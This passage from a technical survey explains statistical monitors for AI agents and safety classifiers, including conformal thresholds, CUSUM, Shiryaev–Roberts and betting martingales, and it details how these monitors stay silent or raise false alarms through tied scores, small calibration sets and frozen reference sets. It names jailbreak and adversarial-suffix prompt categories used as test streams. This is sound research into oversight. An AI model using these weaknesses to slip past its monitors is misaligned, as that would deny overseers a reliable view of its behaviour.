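These false-alarm rates are much closer to the limit than AgentDojo's, perhaps because the tasks were not new. Every task in the calibration and test sets also occurs in the training set, and TerminalBench's 34,397 runs cover only 89 tasks. The results are relevant to a company whose agent repeats familiar jobs, but they provide no evidence about whether the thresholds carry over to new ones.

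On τ²-Bench, all three copies exceeded the 10% limit, as did the copies that Huang and colleagues trained to look further ahead. This may be due to chance rather than a broken assumption. If the runs are independent, the combined standard error from 718 calibration runs and 718 successful test runs is about 1.6 percentage points, so 12.3% is only about one and a half standard errors above the limit. All the copies used the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split could have affected them all. The guarantee allows for such splits because it holds on average over calibration sets.

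Huang and colleagues also trained 48 simpler monitors for comparison. Each is a finite-state machine with at most 8, 16, 32 or 64 states. It moves between states as it reads the steps, and each state has one risk score. At the 10% limit, 25 of the 48 never raised an alarm on any test run, including all 12 for WebArena.

This happened because too many successful runs shared the highest score. Huang and colleagues traced the problem in a closely related type of finite-state monitor on WebArena. With 136 successful calibration runs, the rule allows at most 12 to score above the threshold. But in every copy of the monitor, between 15 and 62 successful runs reached the state with the highest risk score. Any threshold below that score would have caused too many false alarms, so the threshold had to go above it, where no run could set off an alarm.

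The ST-WebAgentBench monitor was also silent, but because it had too few clean units, so more clean templates could give it a threshold. More calibration runs would rarely help the finite-state monitors, because too large a share of good runs reaches the top state. Those monitors need a score with more distinct values. On SkillsBench, Huang and colleagues changed a setting that gave the related monitors 80 to 167 states instead of 9 to 14. The number of silent copies fell from 13 to 1, even though the scores ranked the runs about as well as before.

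Ties can also cause extra false alarms. In an earlier version of the comparison, rounding to 32 bits erased the tiny gap between the threshold and the tied scores just below it. The runs with those scores then set off alarms, which raised the false-alarm rates of several monitors.

### Conformal thresholds and ordinary tuning

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested whether a threshold with a guarantee does better than ordinary tuning on a validation set. They used email filters, not agents, so the unit is one email and a false alarm is a legitimate email that the filter flags. They trained BERT, a small language model, to score the emails, and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability without training them. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the conformal rule allowed at most 19 of 2,000 legitimate emails to set off an alarm.

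| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary tuning: false alarms | Ordinary tuning: detection | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal rule met the target for all three models, while ordinary tuning overshot it fourfold for Claude. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of adjusting scores to match observed frequencies, made no difference for Claude or GPT-4o because they can change the values of the 11 scores but can't separate emails that share a score.

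Claude's 4.0% false-alarm rate is too high to be sampling error. At that rate, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would have set off alarms, while a 1% target allows 17. Tied scores are a more likely cause. Bista and colleagues describe setting the adjusted thresholds at a percentile of the validation scores. If many legitimate emails share the score at that percentile, a filter that flags every email at or above it will flag all of them. An ordinary rule that required a strictly higher score might have done about as well as the conformal one. Bista and colleagues point out that both methods choose among the same few cut-off points, and that an ordinary threshold chosen with the test labels could match the conformal one exactly.

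GPT-4o's detection rate drops because its scores are coarse, like those of the finite-state monitors. One cut-off gives false alarms on 0.1% of legitimate emails and the next on 1.5%, so under a 1% limit the filter has to use the first. Bista and colleagues then let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three per email. Compared with a single random answer, this increased the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random instead raised detection to 80.0%, but the decision on 17.2% of emails then depended on a random number, which would be hard to explain to someone whose email was blocked.

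Bista and colleagues also deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on legitimate emails from Enron and testing on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. BERT's false-alarm rate on the SpamAssassin emails was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin. When they swapped the two sources, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions, so violating exchangeability does not always lead to more false alarms.

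In theory, the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit by as much as the total variation distance between the two kinds of email. A simple text classifier could identify an email's source 97.7% of the time, so the distance is probably close to its maximum of 1, which would allow almost any false-alarm rate. The observed increase was much smaller because the threshold applies only to the scores, which can be similar even when the two collections of emails differ in nearly every word.

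## Raising an alarm when behaviour changes in an endless stream

Most of the false-alarm rates so far are defined over a unit that ends, such as a run, a test case or an email. The software company's agent, however, works through a queue of bug reports that never empties. The supplier may update the model behind the agent on an unpredictable day, and the agent may then begin to fail more commands or delete more tests. The company wants an alarm soon after that day and few alarms before it.

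The changepoint is the moment when behaviour changes. Any alarm before the changepoint is false, and the detection delay is the number of observations between the changepoint and the alarm that follows it. For the company, the stream consists of all the agent's commands, run after run.

### The price of bounding false alarms forever

If the alarm is set at 20 units, the gambler from the coding example has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm on an endless stream. But the gambler bets that 30% of commands fail, so the money shrinks while only 10% do. On average, its logarithm falls by 0.116 per command during that time and rises by 0.154 per command once 30% fail. If the change comes after 1,000 clean commands, the gambler needs about 760 commands to get back to one unit and another 20 to reach the alarm threshold. After 10,000 clean commands, the delay is about 7,600 commands.

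The company can shorten the delay by dividing the one unit among many gamblers, with a new one starting at each command. Suppose gambler number s receives 1/(s(s + 1)) of a unit. These shares add up to 1, so the 5% bound still holds for the total. The gambler who starts just after 1,000 clean commands has lost nothing, but holds only a millionth of a unit and needs about 110 commands to multiply it by 20 million and reach 20 units. A gambler who starts after a million clean commands needs about 200.

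The delay now grows much more slowly, but it still has no upper limit. With shares of this kind, it typically increases with the logarithm of the time before the change (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023, *E-detectors*). Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, derive a similar increase in delay for shares that shrink more slowly.

Saha and Ramdas study monitors that are given no description of normal behaviour in advance, so any behaviour counts as normal if it stays the same. Limiting such a monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% makes its average delay in detecting a change infinite. A stream that shows the new behaviour from the start never changes, so the monitor must never raise an alarm on at least 95% of such streams. A stream that changes to that behaviour at step 50 can, by chance, begin just like one of those.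 The monitor therefore has some chance of never detecting the change, and any chance of an infinite delay makes the average infinite.

### Average run length

Operators of endless streams usually accept that false alarms will happen and set a minimum for the average run length, which is the expected wait for the first false alarm when nothing has changed. If the company's agent takes 200 steps an hour, an average run length of 1,000 steps means a false alarm about every five hours, or almost five a day for each agent that runs around the clock.

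The detection delay grows slowly as the average run length increases. When the average run length A is large, a good monitor's delay is roughly ln(A) divided by the average evidence per observation after the change, which is 0.154 for the gambler. For A = 1,000, this gives 45 commands, or about 13 minutes at 200 commands an hour. To average only one false alarm in 30 days, the company needs A = 144,000, which makes false alarms 144 times rarer and raises the delay to 77 commands, or 23 minutes.

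Small changes are harder to detect. If scores are normally distributed and their mean shifts by m standard deviations, the average evidence per observation is m²/2. With A = 1,000, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 55 observations to detect. For a shift of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,400 observations, which is longer than the average wait for a false alarm, so this monitor's alarms hardly distinguish such a shift from no shift.

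Rules with the same average run length can also differ widely in when they raise false alarms. A rule that raises an alarm at the first step half the time and otherwise at step 1,999 has an average run length of 1,000. Even if false alarms come at a constant rate of one in 1,000 steps, 63% of clean streams have one within the first 1,000 steps. Shin and colleagues use "false alarm rate" to mean 1 divided by the average run length, which is a frequency per observation, not the probability that a stream gets a false alarm.

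### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The company can give every new gambler a full unit of money so that late changes are as easy to detect as early ones. E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, from 1954, tracks the richest gambler's money. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from work by Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts in the 1960s, adds up all the gamblers' money.

Neither procedure has to track thousands of gamblers. Let L_n be the evidence from observation n, the factor by which it multiplies the money of everyone who is playing. For the company, L_n is 3 after a failed command and 7/9 after a successful one. Both procedures start from M_0 = 0. CUSUM then computes

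M_n = L_n × max(M_(n−1), 1),

because the richest gambler at step n is either the previous leader or the newcomer with one unit. Shiryaev–Roberts computes

M_n = L_n × (M_(n−1) + 1),

because the newcomer's unit joins the pot before the bet. The table follows both through seven commands, along with a single gambler who has played from the start.

| Command | Result | L | Single gambler | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
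|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Success | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| 3 | Failure | 3 | 1.81 | 3 | 7.15 |
| 4 | Failure | 3 | 5.44 | 9 | 24.4 |
| 5 | Success | 0.78 | 4.23 | 7 | 19.8 |
| 6 | Failure | 3 | 12.7 | 21 | 62.4 |
| 7 | Failure | 3 | 38.1 | 63 | 190 |

With a threshold of 20, Shiryaev–Roberts raises the alarm at command 4, CUSUM at command 6 and the single gambler at command 7. The difference is small after two successes, but after 1,000 clean commands the single gambler would have almost nothing left, while CUSUM would still start each bet with at least one unit.

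If engineers know the exact distributions before and after the change, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its average run length. The worst case is over both the time of the change and the observations before it. But the optimal threshold for CUSUM depends on the distribution before the change, which engineers would have to know or simulate.

### Why a threshold of 1/α works

Shin and colleagues found a condition that makes the threshold simple even when the distribution is unknown. They call a nonnegative process M an e-detector if, as long as nothing has changed,

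expected M at time τ ≤ expected τ

for every stopping time τ. Suppose the company raises an alarm when M first reaches 1/α, at step N. If there is any chance that a clean stream never sets off the alarm, the expected N is infinite. Otherwise, M is at least 1/α at the alarm, so its expected value at step N is at least 1/α. By the definition, the expected N is at least as large. The average run length is therefore at least 1/α, and a threshold of 1,000 guarantees at least 1,000 steps.

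Shiryaev–Roberts satisfies the definition because the company pays in one unit per step. On a clean stream, a gambler who joins with one unit has an expected holding of at most one unit at any stopping time. Whether the company is still playing when gambler j joins depends only on the steps before j, so the stopping rule can't choose gamblers by how their bets turn out. The expected total at the stop is therefore at most the expected number of units paid in, which is the expected number of steps. CUSUM also satisfies the definition, because the richest gambler never holds more than the whole company.

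The same argument limits early false alarms. If the company stops at the alarm or at step m, whichever comes first, it has paid in at most m units. If an alarm has sounded, it holds at least A units, where A is the threshold. The probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is therefore at most m/A, a bound that Saha and Ramdas also prove for their monitors. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 50 steps is at most 5%. This excludes the odd rule that sounds an alarm at the first step half the time.

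At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM, and both guarantee the same average run length. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when no one can calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM. Their simplest example is a bet that never wins or loses, so L_n = 1 at every step. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is then n and reaches 1,000 at step 1,000, exactly as the bound allows, while CUSUM stays at 1.

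As with a single gambler's bets, the observations needn't be independent. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much from season to season for a simple model. Their null hypothesis was that the team's average points difference was at most −1, and they assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. They set the threshold at 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, and the monitor raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the team's star player, LeBron James, had returned.

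### Betting on how text will change

The Cavaliers' monitor watched a number for a change in a known direction, but a company whose AI system writes text has no such number or direction. If the company chose a narrow measure in advance, such as the share of replies that mention a refund, it would miss most other changes. A measure broad enough to respond to any change would respond slowly to each. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that learns what to measure while it runs.

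Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses the earlier texts in the stream to choose a scoring function f, which should give higher scores after the change than before it. It then scores the new text and subtracts the average score of a calibration set, a fixed collection of texts from before the change. With this difference as r, the evidence is

L = 1 + λr,

with the stake λ fixed at 0.5 and scores between 0 and 1. The monitor feeds L into the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion. If a new text scores 0.8 and the calibration texts average 0.5, L is 1.15. A threshold of 1,000 would take 35 such texts in a row, starting from M = 0.

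To learn f, the monitor first searches the stream so far for the point where the texts before and after differ most on average. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups and uses the classifier's output as f. On a clean stream the division is arbitrary, so the classifier learns noise and the monitor's bets shouldn't win on average. After a real change, the division moves towards the changepoint and the classifier gets better at recognising the new texts. Adapting f in this way doesn't invalidate the bet, because the monitor fixes f before the next text arrives and never uses the calibration set to choose it.

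Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of turning texts into numbers for the classifier. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. Another uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to extract key phrases from each text, then groups the phrases into topics and finds those that have become more or less common. The language model then turns these topics into yes/no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and answers them for every text. A combined monitor averages the M of both approaches, which is valid because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector.

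### A guarantee that depends on the calibration set

The proof requires stronger assumptions than the Cavaliers example. Before the change, the texts must be independent draws from a single distribution, and the calibration set must come from that same distribution. Even then, Zhou and colleagues prove only that the average run length is at least 1/α as the size of the calibration set tends to infinity. They used 30 calibration texts, and the theorem gives no bound for a set of that size.

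The calibration average matters so much because the monitor reuses the same texts at every step, so any error in it doesn't cancel out. In one of the simulations, clean scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.04. If the 30 calibration texts average 0.46, every return is 0.04 too high, and M tends to grow by about 1.4% per step on clean data. It then typically reaches 1,000 after about 200 steps. About one calibration set in six averages 0.46 or less.

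Calibration sets that are off in the other direction can delay a false alarm for a very long time, which raises the average run length. Some operators can therefore get early false alarms even when the average over many calibration sets is long. The averaged guarantee of conformal risk control has the same limitation.

The simulations tested calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 items, with 2,000 clean streams for each setting. The measured average run length fell below the target almost only with 10 calibration items and a target of 10,000. When the scoring function was fixed, the average run length was far above the target, as expected if lucky calibration sets raised the average. At a target of 300, the alarm times with 30 calibration items were distributed much like those of a monitor given the exact clean average, probably because a calibration error has less time to compound before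 M reaches 300.

On restaurant reviews and bird photographs, average run lengths over 100 clean streams per setting were consistent with the targets or above them. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the language-model version on clean streams. They argue that the result carries over because that version differs from the others only in its choice of features. This holds if the language model answers its questions the same way throughout. If a provider replaces the model without notice, the answers may change even though the texts haven't.

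### How quickly the adaptive monitors reacted

To measure delay, Zhou and colleagues introduced changes into the reviews and photographs, and used a real change in clinical notes. The real change came in February 2026, when the supplier of a hospital's AI scribe updated the underlying model. Doctors correct the notes that the scribe drafts, and the monitor tracked those corrections.

| Stream | Change | Shortest delays |
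|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Reviews mentioning atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then the combined monitor |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Combined monitor, then language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Combined monitor, then language-model questions |
| Clinical notes | Update of the scribe's model | Combined monitor and embeddings |

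For comparison, they ran monitors based on conformal tests of shift, with measures fixed in advance. On the reviews, the language-model version raised the alarm only slightly later than a monitor given the true difference between the old and new reviews. A fixed monitor that looked for texts similar to a written description of the change was surprisingly slow, because the description poorly predicted how the embeddings of real reviews differ. The language-model questions did less well on the clinical notes, where the update changed the whole structure of the drafts instead of one or two features.

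The delays were measured under favourable conditions. The monitors placed no bets on the first 30 reviews or photographs, and the change came after 50, so they had bet on only 20 clean items by then rather than months of them. The Shiryaev–Roberts recursion should cope with a later change, but the monitor would also have to find the changepoint in a much longer history. If a stream ended without an alarm, its delay was recorded as the number of items after the change (300, or 150 for the notes), so the averages understate the delays of monitors that missed many changes.

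Zhou and colleagues also drew the items at random from one pool for the period before the change and another for the period after it, so the clean items had no order in time, unlike the company's commands. If the agent works on a database on Monday and a website on Tuesday, the monitor may learn to recognise website commands and correctly reject a null hypothesis that doesn't matter to the company. Using one observation per run would remove the dependence between steps of the same run, but not the difference between Monday's runs and Tuesday's.

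A correct alarm may be caused by an improvement. After the scribe's update, doctors had less unnecessary material to remove, and many reported that the notes had improved. The monitor can detect that the notes have changed and give some indication of how, but the hospital needs a test for a rise in harm to find out whether patients are worse off.

### CUSUM on the steps of an agent

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applies CUSUM to agents directly, but with a different kind of threshold. After each step, the monitor records numbers in three channels: the content of the agent's output, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and the action it took, including errors and response time. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers. The monitor standardises the prediction error in each channel to a value z and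 updates

S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + z_n − κ).

This is CUSUM on a logarithmic scale, with z − κ in place of the logarithm of L. The constant κ makes S drift down while errors are ordinary, so only persistent surprises accumulate. The alarm depends on the highest of the three sums. Averaging everything into one sum would hide a shift in the four uncertainty numbers among the 39 others.

The quantity z − κ isn't the logarithm of a fair bet, so the e-detector proof doesn't apply. Dubey instead takes the highest sum from each healthy validation run and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of these runs, usually 5%, would exceed it. Because S restarts from zero with each run, this share is a false-alarm rate per run, not an average run length. The rate is an estimate, since Dubey adds no margin for a validation set that is small or unrepresentative by chance. With such a margin, the order-statistic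 method behind E-valuator could use the same highest sums to give a guarantee, provided that later runs came from the same distribution.

| Test | Healthy runs with a false alarm | Failing runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 4.4% | 71% |
| Real runs, ordinary randomness | 17% (11 of 63) | 54% |
| Real runs, high randomness | 16% (6 of 38) | 40% |

The threshold worked on simulated data, but on real runs it produced more than three times as many false alarms as the usual 5% budget allows. In another set of highly random runs, 36% of the healthy ones set off an alarm, even though the threshold had been calibrated at the same randomness setting. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. After recalibration on Llama's runs, its AUROC was 0.885.

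CUSUM also needs time to accumulate evidence, and agent failures often end too soon. Over 1,002 runs with deliberate failures, the monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor without memory when at least nine steps remained after the failure began, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer remained. In a public collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 there but caught only 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, about as many as random alarms would.

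### When there is no normal period

All these methods need data from before the change, but there may be hardly any. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three language models keep track of budgets, stocks or similar quantities over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder. A monitor that used the first 30 turns as its baseline would treat the failure as normal.

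Şenol then gave the models a correct summary of the current state at each turn, which prevented the early collapse. Şenol also made the questions harder at known points. A CUSUM monitor of accuracy, with a threshold set on GPT-4o mini, raised no false alarms in that model's 12 unchanging conversations. With the same threshold, it raised a false alarm in 3 of the 12 unchanging conversations with Llama 3 70B. Zero alarms in 12 conversations rules out only false-alarm rates above 22% per conversation, at 95% confidence.

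One conversation also contains little evidence. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and a monitor checks the average of the last 20 turns once, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Şenol calculates that the monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if accuracy falls by at least 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers this to 10 points, because the uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. A monitor that checks after every turn needs a larger drop to have the same chance of detecting it.

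### Seconds and steps

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts update once per observation, however much time passes between observations. Many monitors instead discount old evidence according to elapsed time. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows how this affects a monitor of coding agents. The monitor keeps a "frustration" score that rises when the agent runs into trouble and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. It raises an alarm at every step where the score is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs, changing only the time between actions.

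| Gap between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The agent did exactly the same things in every row. A simpler monitor that Modgil also tested shows why the timing matters. Its score rises by 0.15 for each failed action and fades with the same half-life. If half of all actions fail, the score gains 0.075 per action on average. With one action a minute, the score loses 24% of its value between actions and settles around 0.31, so the alarm stays silent. With an action every 1.5 seconds, it loses only 0.7% between actions and climbs to its ceiling of 1, where the alarm sounds at every step. The average score crosses the alarm threshold of 0.7 when the gap between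 actions is about 25 seconds.

Modgil timed a small, fast model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five debugging jobs. The median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds and the longest was about 16 seconds, so the frustration monitor would have raised an alarm almost constantly. Modgil first presented this as the pace of coding agents in general but later withdrew that claim. A companion study found that more capable models in a commercial coding tool acted more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the frustration score never reached its ceiling.

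A CUSUM monitor that counted failed actions gave the same alarms however much time passed between actions, because its formula doesn't include time. But it was poorly calibrated. It subtracted 0.1 per action, which suits an agent that fails 10% of the time, while the recorded agents failed on between 9% and 64% of their actions. It raised about 26 alarms in a typical run of a few dozen actions. A rule that raises an alarm only when the frustration score rises above 0.7, and rearms once the score drops below 0.5, gave at most three alarms per run at any pace.

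The agent's pace also affects the time between CUSUM's false alarms. At 200 steps an hour, an average run length of 1,000 steps gave one false alarm in about five hours. If an agent takes a step every 1.53 seconds, or about 2,350 an hour, the same monitor would interrupt it with a false alarm about every 25 minutes. To get back to five hours, the company would have to raise the threshold from 1,000 to about 11,800.

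## Detecting when a classifier's calibration data no longer match its inputs

Gao could tell that the AgentDojo test cases differed from the calibration cases only after the monitor had raised too many false alarms. The software company wants an earlier warning. It doesn't know which of this week's runs were good, but it can compare their scores with the scores in its calibration set. The null hypothesis is now that old and new observations are exchangeable, which is the assumption behind the threshold.

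### Betting on ranks

Suppose the company gives each finished run one score. When run number n ends, its conformal p-value is

p = (runs with a higher score + u × runs with the same score) / n.

The counts cover all n runs so far, including the new one, which always ties with itself. The number u is a random number between 0 and 1. A small p-value means the new run ranks near the top.

If the runs are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to hold any of the n ranks, and u spreads the p-value evenly between adjacent ranks, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent of one another, a result that Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, calls the fundamental theorem of conformal prediction. They are independent because earlier p-values depend only on the order of the earlier runs, and every such order is equally likely whichever score came last.

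A gambler can therefore bet that the p-values are not uniform. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by a function of p, which can be any function that is never negative and averages 1 over uniform p-values. A simple choice is 1.5 − p, with which the gambler gains money when new runs rank high. In the table, the scores rise after the third run.

| Run | Score | Runs with a higher score | u | p | Multiplier | Money |
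|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.33 |

If the runs are exchangeable, the money is a conformal test martingale, which means that the expected amount after the next bet equals the current amount. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The company doesn't need to know how clean scores are distributed.

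The bet 1.5 − p loses money if scores fall, so practical versions spread the money over several bets and keep moving some of it between them. Bets linear in p also miss changes that leave the average p-value at 0.5. If scores become more extreme in both directions, p-values pile up near 0 and 1, and a linear bet's gains and losses cancel out on average. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved bets for such cases. One has the multiplier 6p² − 6p + 2, which is about 1.7 at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 but 0.5 at p = 0.5.

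The gambler may look at earlier p-values when choosing a bet, but not at the scores themselves. Suppose someone who knows the agent well sees that its first five scores are unusually low. The sixth will probably rank high among the six, and betting on this would make money even though nothing has changed.

If a monitor ranks each run against all earlier ones, the new, higher scores join the pool. Once they make up most of it, another high score no longer stands out, and the money stops growing. The monitor can avoid this by comparing every new run with one fixed set of old ones, called a frozen reference set.

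### Four safety classifiers and five changes

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors with frozen reference sets. The monitored classifiers estimate the probability that a prompt to a language model is unsafe. Of these classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters.

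Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five other sources:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had reworded
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a mixed language spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages hidden in long conversations
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training
- harmful prompts with a suffix of apparent gibberish, which an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier.

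All the old prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. The tests therefore measure how fast a monitor detects a large change in the scores, not whether it detects a drop in a classifier's accuracy.

The main monitor uses a sliding window to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the reference scores, which are the first 100 or 200 in the stream. For every cut-off, it calculates the share of scores above the cut-off in each group. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For example, if 5% of the reference scores and 40% of the latest scores are above 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.35.

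Leong set the threshold by running this monitor on 50 clean streams, recording the highest KS statistic in each, and taking the 97th percentile of these maxima. Like Dubey's threshold for agents, this threshold has no safety margin for an unlucky sample. Guaranteeing a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent streams, but Leong used only 50, and many of their prompts were shared. One of the 50 contained the same 500 prompts as the clean streams that Leong used to measure false alarms.

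The measured false-alarm rates per 500-prompt clean stream were 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. The expected rate is about 3%, because the threshold was set at the 97th percentile. Leong didn't test whether the small number of calibration streams explains the spread.

All 800 streams with a change eventually set off an alarm, but 68 did so before the change. In 45 cases, a matching clean stream also set off an alarm, and 7 streams had both problems. Leong counts the other 694 (86.8%) as detections. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The delay depended on both the classifier and the source of the new prompts. On reworded prompts, it was 28 prompts for DeBERTa and 70 for Llama Guard. On gibberish suffixes, it was 37 for DeBERTa and 28 for Llama Guard.

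### The sliding window against a martingale

Leong also tested a martingale based on conformal p-values, which rank each new score against 500 fixed reference scores. The p-values are two-sided, so they are small for unusually low or high scores. A new running product starts at 1 with every prompt and is dropped after 50 prompts. Each new p-value multiplies all the current products by 0.3 × p^(−0.7), which is 0.49 at p = 0.5 and 7.5 at p = 0.01. The alarm sounds when any of the 50 current products reaches 1,000, which can happen after only three scores outside the range of the reference set.

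With the same settings for all four classifiers, the martingale had a false-alarm rate of 0% to 1.0% on 200 clean streams per classifier. The sliding window had a higher rate, 2.0% to 9.5%, but missed fewer changes. The next table shows the results when the share of changed prompts rose gradually to 20% over 50 prompts.

| Classifier and scores | Martingale, detection rate | Sliding window, detection rate |
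|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, recorded scores | 93% | 67–87% |
| DeBERTa, simulated scores | 80% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 13% | 97% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 100% |

The range in the first row comes from three ways of setting the sliding window's threshold. For sudden, complete changes, the sliding window also did at least as well as the martingale when Leong tuned the window's threshold to each type of change. An earlier version of the paper reported a large advantage for the martingale, but Leong could not reproduce it and no longer claims it. The martingale's remaining advantage is convenience, because an operator doesn't have to set a separate threshold for each classifier.

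Leong compared delays using another betting test, which bets on the average score instead of ranks. When both monitors had the same 500 reference scores, the sliding window needed 27.5 prompts on average and the betting test 35.7. In a harder comparison, in which only 30% of prompts changed, the size of the reference set mattered more than the choice of test. With 500 reference scores, both monitors detected the change in all 10 streams, the sliding window after 72 prompts and the betting test after 123. With 100 reference scores, the sliding window detected it in only 4.

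Small, persistent changes are hard to detect with a short window because no single window looks unusual enough. In Leong's simulations, the sliding window detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when 20% or more of the prompts had changed. CUSUM, which accumulates evidence over time, reached that detection rate when 4% of the prompts had changed, but it took about 930 prompts.

### One unlucky reference set

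The martingale's false-alarm rates were measured, and Leong doesn't claim to have proved a bound on them. Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair whatever has happened so far. This holds when the monitor ranks each score against all earlier ones, because the p-values are then independent. With a frozen reference set, each p-value is still valid by itself, but they all depend on the same set, so they are no longer independent.

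An error in the reference set affects every later bet, as with Zhou and colleagues' fixed calibration texts. Suppose the company freezes the scores of nine clean runs, and the gambler bets that later runs will score above all nine. Averaged over possible reference sets, a new clean run has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so. The bet on the first new run is therefore fair if it multiplies the gambler's money by 3 when the run scores above all nine and by 7/9 when it doesn't.

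Suppose the nine scores happened to be low, so that 30% of all clean runs score above the highest of them. Each later clean run then multiplies the money by 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7/9 = 1.44 on average, and the money typically reaches 20 after about 20 clean runs. If the company had ranked each run against all earlier ones, the new scores would have corrected the error.

A less unusual reference set can also cause a false alarm. In the long run, this bet gains whenever more than 18.6% of clean runs score above all nine reference runs. The chance that nine random clean runs all score that low is 0.814^9, or about 16%. So on an endless stream of clean runs, at least about 16% of companies using this monitor would get a false alarm, although the intended limit is 5%.

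Leong's test of the martingale couldn't reveal this problem because it drew its clean streams at random from the same 500 scores that formed the reference set, so the two matched perfectly. A simulation of the other betting test shows the effect better. Over 500 clean prompts, the test's false-alarm rate was between 0% and 0.8% when it was given the true average score. Estimating the average from 500 scores raised the rate to between 1.0% and 4.5%, and using a larger reference set of 2,000 scores lowered it to between 0.2% and 2.2%.

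Another gap in the proof concerns the number of gamblers. If every bet were fair, each gambler would have at most a 0.1% chance of reaching 1,000, so the chance that at least one of 50 gamblers did would be at most 5%. But 500 gamblers start during a stream of 500 prompts, and adding their chances in the same way gives a bound of 50%. A guarantee for the whole stream would need a higher threshold or progressively smaller error allowances for later gamblers.

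### Allowing for expected changes

A test of exchangeability reacts to any change in the inputs, including changes that the company expects and can handle. Suppose half of the company's calibration runs were on Python code and half on JavaScript, and JavaScript runs tend to get higher scores. If a new customer raises the JavaScript share to 80%, the average score rises even though the agent handles each language as before.

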